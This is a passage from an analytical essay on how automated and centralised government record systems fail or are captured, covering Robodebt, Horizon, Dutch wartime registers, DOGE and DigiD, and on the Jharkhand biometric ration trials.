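Organised challenges ended the practice in all three cases. Robodebt recipients who won at the tribunal cancelled only their own debts, and even Masterton's lawsuit cancelled only hers. Legal aid lawyers, a union and the postmasters' alliance could keep going until they won a wider ruling or a settlement. Journalists and members of parliament helped them by finding more people with the same complaint.

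The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also relied largely on public scrutiny. Its 57 recommendations included a clear route to review, plain explanations of automated decisions, access to the algorithms for independent experts, and a body to audit such systems. It recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and legally requiring public servants to help the Ombudsman. It asked for more face-to-face support and for contact by telephone or in person, but not for a right to refuse automated decisions.

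The weakness of this approach is the time it takes. Robodebt lasted almost five years, and postmasters waited two decades. Supporters of a parallel manual process argue that it would have exposed the errors sooner, and Horizon is their best example. Suppose the software shows that a branch should have £12,000 in cash, but the till contains £10,000, which matches the total in a handwritten ledger. Either the ledger is incomplete or Horizon's figure is £2,000 too high. One such branch proves little, because a dishonest postmaster could falsify the ledger. But if 200 branches chosen at random had kept both sets of books, and several had shown a shortfall only in Horizon, the Post Office would have struggled to blame every postmaster. This would have required a great deal of duplicate bookkeeping.

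The gap between 85% and 44% in Michigan was so wide that carefully reinvestigating 50 cases of each kind would probably have revealed it. Comparing how often staff and software found fraud would have been less useful, because a difference in those rates does not show which was right.

For Robodebt, the argument for a parallel process is weaker. The department already had its own pilot, experienced staff and years of manual reviews, and the warnings these produced did not stop the scheme. Fujitsu and the Post Office also had information about bugs that they did not share with defendants. A parallel process exposes faults to the people who run it, and in both cases some of them already knew. A parallel process whose results also went to an auditor, a court or the press might have saved postmasters many years.

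### The errors that nobody finds

Governments usually hold an inquiry of this kind after a campaign or lawsuit has succeeded. A collection of inquiries therefore makes voice look more effective than it is, because it leaves out failed campaigns and faults that nobody campaigned against.

People were likely to notice the errors these three systems made, because the systems demanded money, often a lot of it, from people who knew they had done nothing wrong. People have much less reason to complain about a fault that underpays everyone by A$3 a fortnight, or that leaves someone unaware of a benefit they are entitled to. Even among Horizon claimants, some had lost only tens or hundreds of pounds, and other people may have paid such sums, blamed themselves and forgotten about it.

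Inquiries also miss the mistakes that software prevents, because nobody sets up an inquiry to count them. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute's book, the earlier computerisation of Australian benefits protected people from some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced staff.

The accounting program Capture shows how long a fault can stay hidden. Some British post offices used it between 1992 and 2000, before Horizon. In 2024, after the Horizon scandal had made people look again at older cases, the consultancy Kroll concluded that Capture was probably faulty too, according to Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*. In October 2026 the government announced an investigation into other software from before Horizon. Branches stopped using those programs more than 25 years ago, and some of the postmasters who could have described the errors will have died.

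## Case reports of capture by governments, occupiers and suppliers

Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon performed their intended tasks badly. A captured system may work perfectly but serve someone its users or legislature never authorised, in which case accurate records make the harm worse.

Centralisation makes capture easier. Someone who wants to misuse 400 separate municipal registers has to get into 400 offices, find officials in each who will help, and combine records that may not match. With one national database, they can get complete records in a single format through one administrator's account, and have to replace only the few people who refuse.

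Suppose one registrar in five would refuse to hand over records. With 400 offices, the captor gets about 80% of the records. With a single office, he has an 80% chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing. The average is the same, but he can dismiss one registrar in a morning, while replacing 80 takes much longer. This assumes that registrars decide independently. If they all follow the same ministry's instructions, 400 offices may comply as easily as one.

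### The Dutch registers under German occupation

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. From 1938 each resident had a personal card that showed their address and religion, and clerks updated it after every move. A national inspectorate made sure all municipalities followed the same rules. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a study of how governments have misused population data, reports that the country's chief statistician, H. W. Methorst, wrote that the system would follow people from cradle to grave and help both local administration and social research.

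After the invasion of May 1940, the occupiers wanted municipalities to compile a list of all Jews from these cards. J. L. Lentz, who ran the inspectorate, advised against it because the cards recorded only membership of a Jewish congregation, and tracing everyone's grandparents would take years (Tammes, 2009, *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*). So in January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to fill in a form with 20 questions, and Lentz wrote the instructions.

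By early May, 1,038 of the 1,050 municipalities had replied. Lentz sent forms back to 324 of them for correction. A total of 160,820 people registered, and the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as fully Jewish. Clerks marked those people's cards with a J and attached a clip so that colleagues could find them quickly. From the summer of 1941, every citizen also had to carry a new identity card that was hard to forge. Jewish people's identity cards were marked with a J as well.

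Detailed records also let the occupiers check what people told them. Among people classed as fully Jewish, 18,886 stated in 1941 that they were married to a non-Jew, which later exempted them from deportation. Officials doubted the number and demanded a new declaration, which only about 9,500 people had made by the end of November 1942.

The municipalities kept the cards under central rules. Dividing the records among many offices gave little protection because the offices all obeyed the same instructions. After the war, the Dutch authorities stopped recording religion in the register and the census, and deliberately kept the register decentralised. Removing religion seems the stronger safeguard, because anyone who later takes control of the register cannot search it for information that was never recorded.

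#### Hiding, forging and burning

Very few people refused to register. Many assumed that the authorities could find the information in other records and that neighbours and colleagues already knew who was Jewish. For most, exit later meant going into hiding. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that at least 28,000 people tried to hide and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them.

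People in hiding needed false papers, which the police could check against the registers. On 27 March 1943, eight months after the deportations began, nine members of a resistance group that forged identity cards entered the Amsterdam registry dressed as police officers. They emptied the filing cabinets, set fire to the papers and blew up part of the building. The fire destroyed only 15% of the data. But the archive was unusable for a long time, and sympathetic clerks inserted false entries in the confusion, according to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. An informer betrayed the group, and the Nazis shot most of the attackers.

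In April 1944 British bombers destroyed the building in The Hague where officials could verify any identity card. The raid killed 59 employees, including some who had secretly been sabotaging the checks. According to Anne Frank House, the raid made forgery much easier, but the Dutch government in London had taken a long time to understand the danger posed by the archive.

A state needs to destroy such records before an occupier obtains them, and even that may not protect the people listed. In Denmark, the Jewish congregation moved its papers to public archives nine days before German soldiers raided its offices. When the Germans tried to round up Denmark's 8,000 Jews soon afterwards, someone leaked the plan, and about 7,200 escaped to Sweden by boat. In Athens, the Italians destroyed their lists before withdrawing, and a rabbi refused to compile new ones. The Germans ordered Jews to register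 at the synagogue instead, and deported them in March 1944. Missing records delayed the Germans in both places, but Denmark's Jews also had somewhere to flee.

Officials could sometimes refuse the occupiers' demands. In December 1942 the occupiers wanted to use the registers to call up men for forced labour in Germany. K. J. Frederiks, the top official at the interior ministry, forbade this and threatened to resign, because he thought mayors and clerks would not accept it. But no registry official had protested against registering the Jews, according to *Afrekening met de ‘Nederlandse paradox’ in de Holocaust* in the opinion weekly Wynia's Week. A large staff who could refuse orders is therefore weak protection for a minority they do not see as their own.

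#### How much the registers explain

About 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson think the registers played an important part. Part of their evidence is that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, which they attribute to refugees avoiding registration. Croes later found no nationwide difference in survival between Jews of Dutch and German nationality, which weakens this point, though "other" foreigners survived at a higher rate.

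Tammes compared 21 territories that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. Where registration came before deportation, the share of Jews killed ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian rule. Of the four territories with no registration, Denmark had few deaths and the other three each lost over 90% of their Jews. On average, deaths were higher where registration was less complete, although the pattern could easily be due to chance. The comparison shows that mass murder did not require a register. It is weaker evidence about Amsterdam, because the killers in the Baltic states and Ukraine shot people close to their homes, with help from local collaborators, and had little need for an address list.

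Croes compared the survival rates of Jews in different Dutch towns. Around 25% survived in Amsterdam, 52% in Enschede and 13% in Assen, although all three towns used the same registration method. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes concludes that registration did not doom people and could at most make persecution easier.

That conclusion is sound, but his method cannot measure how much easier. A condition shared by every town may have raised the number of deaths in all of them without explaining why towns differ. Croes's explanation, that the Dutch police were better than the Belgian police at finding hidden Jews, accounts for only part of the gap between the two countries. He estimates that at most 8,240 of about 30,000 people in hiding were caught in Belgium. At that rate, about 4,300 more people would have survived in the Netherlands, which accounts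 for three points of the 33-point difference in survival rates. This calculation uses the minimum figure of 12,000 Dutch arrests, so the true number may be higher.

Tammes also thinks that registration explains part of the high Dutch death toll, because most people received a summons by post or were taken from the address on their card. The registers probably led to more deaths, but no study has shown how many.

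### The databases left behind in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they inherited several databases that the United States and its allies had helped to build. One was the Afghan government's payroll system for soldiers and police. MIT Technology Review reported that it held about half a million records, each with about 40 items, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for a recruit. Commanders had been claiming wages for soldiers who did not exist, and the system used fingerprints to make this harder.

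The Taliban also obtained portable scanners that American troops had used to record fingerprints, faces and eyes. It is unclear how much data each device held. But in 2022 German security researchers bought used American military scanners on eBay, and one contained the names and biometric data of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

Human Rights Watch reported in November 2021 that the Taliban had used the old government's employment records to find former members of the security forces, and had killed or abducted many of them. The evidence that the Taliban searched the biometric databases is weaker. Some people have described fighters scanning their fingerprints or eyes, but these accounts do not establish which records the fighters compared the scans with, or whether the comparison worked. The Taliban could also have identified former policemen through neighbours or paper staff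 lists.

A soldier could not opt out of the payroll system and still be paid. The state could have planned to delete the data in an emergency, but the government collapsed within days. A deletion plan also requires a backup somewhere safe, or an accidental order would stop everyone's wages. Collecting less data would have been more reliable. The system needed fingerprints to prevent double payment, but it is hard to see why it needed the names of village elders.

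### DOGE and the records of the American state

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending. Elon Musk led the team in public. The president told agencies to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The Treasury's payment system sends nearly 90% of federal payments, and the Social Security Administration holds data on almost everyone who has worked in the United States.

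According to press reports, David Lebryk, the career official in charge of Treasury payments, and Michelle King, the acting head of Social Security, both left after resisting DOGE's requests. The administration then needed to replace only these two officials for DOGE to obtain access to both systems.

#### The legal arguments

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to disclose personal records without consent, but it lets an agency's own employees see the records they need for their work. The administration argued that DOGE staff were working for the agencies and needed the data to find waste and fraud. This argument has some merit, because a president is entitled to supervise the executive branch, and someone looking for payments to dead people needs to compare death records with payment records.

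Unions and a retirees' group sued the Social Security Administration, arguing that giving DOGE unrestricted access to its data broke the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. Judge Ellen Hollander found that they would probably win. Fortune (2025) reported that she called DOGE's work a "fishing expedition" based on little more than suspicion. Her April 2025 order still allowed trained and vetted DOGE staff to use anonymised data, and to see more if they could explain a specific need.

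An appeals court kept her order in place later that month. The majority found that DOGE's access exceeded that of all but a few of the agency's most trusted employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). The dissenting judges thought the challengers had alleged no concrete harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Full 4th Cir. to Review Bar on DOGE Social Security Access* explains. Their objection had some legal merit, since people usually cannot tell whether anyone has opened their records, let alone show how it harmed them.

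#### How the courts ruled

The Supreme Court suspended Judge Hollander's order in June 2025, so DOGE could use the records while the case continued. In August, a panel of the same appeals court overturned a separate order that had kept DOGE out of records at the Treasury, the Education Department and the federal personnel office, according to *Federal appeals court gives DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies* (Sandiford, 2025).

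On 10 April 2026 the full appeals court also cancelled the Social Security order. It held that the challengers had not shown, on the evidence available a year earlier, that they would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order (Bloomberg Government, *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*, 2026). *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in May that the court had refused that spring to rehear the August case and had sent it back to the trial judge. These rulings concern temporary protection, and none finally decides whether the access was lawful. In a separate lawsuit by 19 states, a New York judge blocked DOGE from the Treasury's payment systems in February 2025 and later allowed access to staff who had completed training and vetting.

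Whether this was capture depends partly on what DOGE did with the data. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to Judge Hollander's court, saying that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server and that one had signed an agreement with a group that hoped to overturn election results. The department had not found that the group received any data. *Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals Says DOJ'S Erroneous Statements in Case Over* (2026), a statement by the Alliance for Retired Americans, one of the challengers, reports that the appeals judges called the department's earlier errors "alarming". Congress has long accepted checking for fraud as a reason to use such data, but helping a campaign to contest an election would clearly not qualify.

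Individuals had no exit. An American cannot withdraw her earnings record and still draw a pension, and visiting a local office does not remove the record from the system. Changing supplier would not have helped either, because the people who wanted the data ran the government. People could still object, mostly through the courts. In the Social Security case, the courts restricted access to the data for about eleven weeks, from a first temporary order in March 2025 until the Supreme Court intervened in June.

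Legal protections can also fail in a crisis. Seltzer and Anderson recount that Congress set aside the confidentiality of the American census in both world wars. In early 1942, before Congress did so for the second time, the census director offered to help the military check confidential information about individual Japanese Americans. The bureau also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The maps contained no names, but they helped the army plan the removals.

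### The prosecutor's email and the Dutch login

A foreign government may be able to interfere with a public service through its supplier. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. American companies need permission to provide services to people on the sanctions list. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

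Microsoft gives a different account. It acknowledges that Khan was disconnected from its services after months of contact with the court, but says it never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. It has not said publicly who disconnected him. If the court did so to protect its contract, Microsoft's statement could be accurate and the sanctions would still have had their effect.

Khan could leave for another email provider, though he lost an address that his contacts knew. The court took longer to change supplier. In late 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. A campaigner told a Dutch parliamentary hearing on digital identity that nine of the court's staff were by then under American sanctions.

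#### A takeover that the government stopped

That hearing was about DigiD, the login that 16.5 million people use for taxes, benefits, health records and pensions. They used it 645 million times in 2025, or about 39 times each, according to Computer Weekly's *US bid for Dutch ID infrastructure raises sovereignty concerns*. Logius, a government body, controls the DigiD software, but Solvinity, a private Dutch company, has run the underlying platform since 2020. In November 2025 the American IT company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity.

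Opponents worried about American sanctions and about the Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American investigators demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg, was more worried about sanctions, because a president can impose them alone, while the Cloud Act involves a court. Kyndryl replied that it had technical, organisational and legal safeguards, and that it already worked for other governments with strict rules on foreign control.

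Three citizens asked a court to stop the government from extending Solvinity's contract, but they lost on 6 May 2026, according to NL Times' *Government wins case to extend DigiD provider Solvinity contract despite U.S. takeover* (2026). Later that month the government prohibited Kyndryl's takeover of Solvinity. Its investment screening office had concluded that American authorities might obtain sensitive information through Kyndryl. This was the first ban under the Dutch rules on foreign investment in telecoms, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Dutch Government Blocks Kyndryl’s Acquisition of Solvinity in First-Ever Telecom FDI Prohibition* (2026).

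Kyndryl had dropped its €100 million bid for Solvinity by August, but Solvinity and its main shareholder had asked the government to reconsider, according to DutchNews' *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity* (2026). Cybernews' *Dutch government delivers final blow to Kyndryl’s Solvinity acquisition* reported that the government upheld the ban on the takeover on 13 October and that Kyndryl accepted the decision.

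The Dutch government has not published its full reasoning, which makes it hard to judge how serious the risk was. Prompers and Coleman, lawyers at Linklaters, also point out that a British private equity firm has owned most of Solvinity since 2014, so the company was already outside EU ownership. The decision suggests that the government was worried about the reach of American law and politics in particular.

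In one survey, 87% of people said they would stop using DigiD if the sale went through, according to IamExpat's *US takeover of DigiD operator too high a risk*. If users had followed through at that rate, over 14 million people would have needed another way to deal with the state. The article also says that many services are almost impossible to reach without DigiD, so most people would probably have kept using it. The survey was still a useful way to voice opposition, as was a petition with 140,000 signatures.

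The Dutch government could not leave Solvinity quickly either. It extended the company's contract while the sale was still in doubt, then used its power over the sale to keep the supplier based in the Netherlands. That was much cheaper than moving DigiD. But this power applies only when a company is being sold, so it would not help where the hosting company is already American, as HMRC's is.

### Digital sovereignty and its limits

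The Solvinity campaign relied on the idea of digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control the technology its public services depend on. The argument is strongest for services like DigiD, because a government cannot bargain with a foreign president while its citizens are unable to log in, as it can with a supplier over the price of software. A threat to cut off access may influence trade talks or foreign policy even if nobody carries it out.

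Domestic control also has drawbacks. A small national host may have fewer security staff than Amazon or Microsoft and cost more for the same service. More importantly, domestic control protects citizens from foreign governments but not from their own. DOGE used systems under American control, and Dutch officials created the Dutch registers. Moving all of a country's records from an American cloud to one state data centre makes foreign sanctions less dangerous but domestic capture easier.

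Hosting data at home is also a poor defence against invasion. Ukrainian law used to require most government data to stay inside the country. Parliament relaxed the rule in February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and the government then copied important registers to foreign clouds, including those of Amazon and Microsoft. Estonia keeps copies of its main registers in a Luxembourg data centre with legal protections like those of an embassy. Both arrangements protect the state's ability to keep operating, though an invader who seizes the original servers may still read the data on them.

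The best hosting location depends on which danger is more likely. An American cloud may be the safer choice for a country next to a hostile army, but a court under American sanctions has good reason to avoid one. Encryption can reduce this trade-off if only the government holds the keys, because the host cannot read the data, but the host can still switch the service off.

### What it takes to leave a supplier

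A government that wants to leave a supplier has to take its records with it, run software that can use them, and keep the service working during the move. It can prepare for each of these.

| Preparation | What it makes possible | What it costs | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular data export | Recovering the records without the supplier's help | Storage, and staff to test the copies | Records alone do not run a service |
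| Open standards | Using another company's software with the same records | Adapting existing systems, and sometimes losing special features | Two products can follow one standard and still differ |
| Second host | Moving the service within hours or days | A second bill every year, and regular practice | Fails if both hosts answer to the same government |

Even copying data takes time. Korea's lost G-Drive held 858 terabytes, which would take about 79 days to copy at one gigabit per second and about eight days at ten. A government that has never tried an export may not learn how long it takes until a crisis.

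A second host is a form of insurance, so its value depends on the size and likelihood of the loss. Suppose a smaller second site for a login service costs €3 million a year plus €500,000 a year for practice runs, or €35 million over ten years. If losing the login abruptly would cost the country €500 million, the second site is worth buying when the chance of such a loss over the decade is above 7%. Nobody knows how likely sanctions are to cause such a loss, which is one reason the argument over sovereignty rarely ends in agreement.

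Governments that have tried to leave a software supplier have had mixed results. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved about 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software by late 2025, and expected to save €15 million in licence fees in 2026 after a one-off investment of €9 million. Munich had moved most of its computers to Linux by 2013, but its council voted in 2017 to return to Windows, partly because staff had trouble exchanging files with other offices. Open standards are less useful to a city when the organisations it works with don't use them.

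#### The EU's switching rules

The EU Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since September 2025. A contract cannot require more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge only their own costs for switching, and nothing from 12 January 2027.

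The Act requires companies that rent out basic computing power to take reasonable steps to help customers get a similar result elsewhere. Companies that sell ready-made software must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common, machine-readable format.

These rules remove some of the artificial costs that suppliers add. They do not cover the costs of rewriting software, training staff or running two systems during the move, which are often larger. Some duties do not apply to services that are mostly custom-built for one customer, which are common in government. Suppliers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

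Two months' notice and a 30-day move take about three months, which suits a planned departure, but sanctions can take effect the day they are imposed. A public body that expects service to end abruptly needs a second host that is already running.

### Abuse under dispersed control

The cases above are among the worst or best known, so they cannot show how often capture happens. Many European countries have kept detailed population registers for generations without a catastrophe like the Dutch one. Six of the ten cases of misuse that Seltzer and Anderson list come from the Holocaust, and they warn that the cases may not be representative. The list also leaves out abuse that remained local and left few records.

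American voter registration shows how dispersed control can hide abuse. Until 1965, county officials in much of the South decided who could register, and many turned away Black applicants with tests that they graded as they pleased. There was no central system to capture, but federal lawyers had to go through paper applications county by county to prove discrimination. The Supreme Court noted in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) that this could take 6,000 hours for one case. In Dallas County, Alabama, four years of litigation raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 adults.

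Each county had one registration office, so Black residents had few ways to avoid it short of moving away. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 in effect let them opt out of the local system by allowing the federal government to send its own examiners to register voters.

Personal data can leak from small offices too. In 2016 the Associated Press asked American police forces about officers who had looked up former partners, neighbours or journalists in confidential databases. It found that officers had been fired or suspended, or had resigned, over such searches more than 325 times in three years. The national total was unknown because no agency collected figures from the thousands of separate forces.

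A central system can record every search in one log, where an auditor can look for an official who keeps opening her ex-husband's file. Hardly anyone would notice such searches if the records were paper cards in hundreds of town halls. The log is much less useful against the people who run the system, because they may also control the log and appoint the auditor. Keeping a copy of the log with a court or parliament would make it harder for them to hide a search, but would not prevent them from making one.

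## Experiments on mandatory systems and human reviewers

Case reports can show who lost out under a system, but not how the same people would have fared without it. That requires a comparison with a similar group whom the system has not yet reached. In 2016, the Indian state of Jharkhand made this possible by letting three economists randomise the order in which areas began checking fingerprints before handing out food rations. In their journal article, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), they concluded that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point. The detailed estimates are in a working paper with the same title (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020).

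### A fingerprint for a bag of rice

India's Public Distribution System sells rice and wheat to poor households at 80% to 90% below the market price. Each household has a ration card and an assigned shop. The shop's dealer can earn far more by selling the grain on the open market, so he has a reason to give cardholders too little. In early 2017, in areas still waiting for the fingerprint checks, about 20% of the goods the government sent to shops, by value, never reached households, a loss the economists call leakage.

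Under the old procedure, a member of the household showed the card and the dealer wrote the sale in a ledger, which officials rarely audited. The new machines checked the customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national identity system. They worked only if the household had linked at least one member's Aadhaar number to its card, and 23% of households had not done so.

The researchers randomly chose 87 of 132 sub-districts to get the machines first, while the other 45 waited until spring 2017. The sub-districts averaged about 96,000 people. The sample represents 15.1 million beneficiaries, although the researchers interviewed only about 3,800 households. They compared what these households said they received with official records of what the government sent. Spending records alone would have been misleading, because government spending falls both when dealers steal less and when families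 receive less.

On average, the fingerprint check by itself barely changed what households received. They got goods worth 463 rupees a month in areas still waiting for the machines and about one rupee less in areas that had them, a difference well within the margin of error. Leakage did not fall, because the government still sent every shop its full allocation. At most 3% of ration cards belonged to people who did not exist, so there were few impostors to catch. But collecting rations became harder, and wasted trips to the shop doubled from 0.13 to 0.26 per household a month.

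A minority of households also suffered serious losses that the average does not show. The share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, from about 15%, though this estimate is only weakly distinguishable from chance. The evidence is much firmer for households with unlinked cards, whose chance of receiving anything fell by ten percentage points, from 85%. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the check alone caused nearly 300,000 people to lose their rations.

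The state later deleted 144,161 cards in the ten study districts between October 2016 and May 2018, including 38% of the unlinked cards and 3% of the linked ones. In the survey sample, 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households and so were not fakes, though some of these households may have been ineligible for other reasons. The deletions were not randomised.

### Offline machines and missing overrides

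Four in five shops had a machine that checked fingerprints online. Another 15% had offline machines, which stored the fingerprint and uploaded it later, so a bad connection could not stop a sale. The remaining 4% switched between the two.

Offline machines made no clear difference. Households received an estimated two rupees a month more with online machines, two less with offline machines and 37 less with the mixed type, but all three changes were within the margin of error. The state assigned machine types by each shop's connection, not at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main trial. Still, it suggests that offline mode did not address the main problem, since the people who lost most had unlinked cards.

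If a fingerprint failed three times, the customer could ask for a one-time code by text message, but this didn't help people without a phone. Dealers had no effective way to override the machine and serve a customer they knew, so the trial cannot show how many people an override would have helped. The nearest evidence comes from Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, where a 2019 study by Arshi Aadil and others found few reports of people losing food rations because of Aadhaar checks. The study credited several override methods for this, but it was not an experiment.

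In the areas with machines, 53% of surveyed households preferred the machines and 47% preferred the old paper procedure. Of those who preferred paper, 43% said that it let anyone collect rations for them. Of those who preferred the machines, 38% liked that nobody else could collect in their name. Letting anyone collect had helped a bedridden widow with a kind neighbour, but it had also exposed others to theft.

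### When the state acted on the records

In July 2017 Jharkhand introduced a policy called reconciliation, which deducted the grain each dealer should still have had in stock from his delivery. If a shop needed 100 sacks a month and its records showed 20 left over, the state would send 80.

The state counted leftover grain from every month since a shop had received its machine, which was eleven months in the areas that got machines first and two in the others. By this count, the average shop should have had 7,715 kilograms in the early areas and 3,346 in the late areas. Many dealers had already sold their leftovers or let them spoil, so when deliveries fell they had too little to hand out.

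Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so Muralidharan and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead compared July with the trend over the previous six months. The table shows the first month's changes for rice and wheat, in rupees per ration card.

| | Early areas | Late areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value sent to shops | 182 | 92 |
| Fall in value households received | 62 | 20 |
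| Fall in leakage | 121 | 72 |
| Rise in share of households receiving none | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Most of the cut came out of the dealers' gains, but households bore a third of it in the early areas and about a fifth in the late ones. The team estimates that an extra 1.2 to 1.7 million people received nothing that month. The range reflects the team's assumptions about when districts outside the trial got their machines. Adding the 300,000 who lost rations because of the fingerprint check gives the total of 1.5 to 2 million. Many of these people may have gone without rations for only a month, but that is still a long time for a household that depends on them.

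As a check, the researchers looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. Deliveries of these goods barely changed in July, which supports the view that reconciliation caused the fall in grain. The check is imperfect because the share of households receiving any of these goods also fell in the early areas, by about six points. Perhaps families whom the dealer turned away without grain also left without salt.

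Customers also began to sign for more grain than they took home. Their fingerprints confirmed only that they had been at the shop, not how much grain they received. A dealer could truthfully tell a customer that if she signed only for what he gave her, the shop would receive less the following month.

Dealers and households both complained, and Jharkhand suspended reconciliation after four months. It brought the policy back in 2018.

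Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the harm on how the state handled the transition. To test this, they used random variation in how long shops had kept digital records to estimate what would have happened if every dealer had started with a clean slate. In that case, leakage would have fallen by 66 rupees per card, about three-quarters of its earlier level, and households would have received seven rupees more. A clean slate would probably have done much less harm. But the margin of error on the seven-rupee gain is about 25 rupees either way, so households could still have lost 18 rupees, nearly as much as they actually lost in the late areas.

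### The argument with Drèze

The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera had studied the same reform with two colleagues, surveying 890 households in June 2017, and described the fingerprint check as "pain without gain". In September 2020, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi welcomed the trial's confirmation of that finding but objected to how its authors had presented it to the public. Newspaper articles and a tweet had given the impression that a randomised experiment had found a fall in corruption, but that result came from the later, non-randomised part of the study.

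Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, accepted that they should have made this distinction. They still defended the finding, because nobody had offered another reason why deliveries and leakage fell suddenly in July, only for the reconciled goods, and by more where the records went back further. They also noted that before reconciliation began, dealers in the early areas expected the going bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower, presumably because they foresaw smaller illicit profits. Only about a third of the dealers answered that question.

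The disagreement was mainly about whether the fall in corruption lasted. Drèze and colleagues described it as a temporary recovery of grain that dealers had taken earlier. In a closing comment that November, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) wrote that they did not insist on a randomised trial but had seen no convincing evidence of a sustained reduction. The working paper's estimates support them. In the early areas, leakage started 121 rupees below trend in July and rose by 51 rupees a month, which would put it about 32 rupees above trend by October. Households would still have been receiving about 23 rupees less than the trend predicted.

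The researchers reply that the state had largely stopped enforcing the policy by then, so the July results are a better guide to what reconciliation can do. That is reasonable if a government can keep enforcing the policy. But in Jharkhand the pressure to grant exemptions came partly from the harm the policy did, so the weak enforcement was also one of the policy's effects.

Drèze and colleagues dismissed the clean-slate estimate as speculative and doubted its statistical method. Their doubts about the method are less convincing than the case for it, because the trial's lottery created the difference in record-keeping. The estimate could still be imprecise.

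Drèze and his co-authors put leakage in Jharkhand at 80% to 85% in the years up to 2008, so most of the improvement came before the fingerprint machines arrived. They credit that improvement to wider coverage, computerised records, public audits and better knowledge of what each family was owed. These measures gave people more power to complain without requiring anyone to pass a test at the shop. No trial has isolated their effect, so their contribution is less certain than the harm from the fingerprint check.

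### A biometric system that people liked

The same three economists had earlier run a larger trial in Andhra Pradesh. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Building State Capacity*, randomised the order in which 158 sub-districts with 19 million people introduced biometric Smartcards for collecting public employment scheme wages and pensions.

Workers in the Smartcard areas received their wages ten days sooner and spent 21 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Their households' earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while the government spent no more, because officials were stealing less. Leakage fell by 10.8 percentage points, or about a third. About nine in ten people who had used the new system preferred it.

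The trial found no sign that vulnerable people did worse. The households that received least in the Smartcard areas did at least as well as those that received least elsewhere, although some individuals may still have lost a payment.

| | Jharkhand | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| What people collected | Subsidised food | Wages and pensions in cash |
| Speed | Over 90% of households reported biometric checks after six months | About half of payments used Smartcards after two years |
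| If the biometric check was impossible | A text-message code for some, and no effective override | Payment by the older, manual method |
| Main aim | Saving public money | Better service for recipients |
| Who gained from lower leakage | The government, for a few months | Recipients |

People in Andhra Pradesh could still get paid in the old way, but this was not an opt-out right. Senior officials wanted every payment to use a Smartcard but did not achieve this. They also provided generous manual overrides and gave people time to enrol. What remained of the old system was therefore there partly by design and partly because the new one was late, and in both cases it protected recipients without a card.

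Muralidharan and colleagues explain the states' different results more by political priorities than by the overrides. They think the overrides and other choices followed from those priorities. The two trials cannot show whether this explanation is right, because the states also differed in their programmes, their pace and the quality of their administration.

A non-randomised comparison within Andhra Pradesh also helps a little. Payments became faster for everyone in the villages that switched, with or without a card, probably because a bank employee now paid people in the village itself. That benefit did not depend on compulsion. Theft, however, fell only for people who had Smartcards. Defenders of mandatory systems can fairly take this as evidence that a manual route also gives dishonest officials a chance to steal. A state that keeps a manual route should audit it, for example by phoning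 a sample of the people recorded as paid by hand.

### Indiana without its caseworkers

Indiana provides evidence from a richer country. Starting in October 2007, the state handed much of its welfare administration to a group of companies led by IBM. In 59 of its 92 counties, call centres, a website and a central document office replaced caseworkers assigned to particular families. The governor cancelled the contract two years later, and the state brought back more local and face-to-face help.

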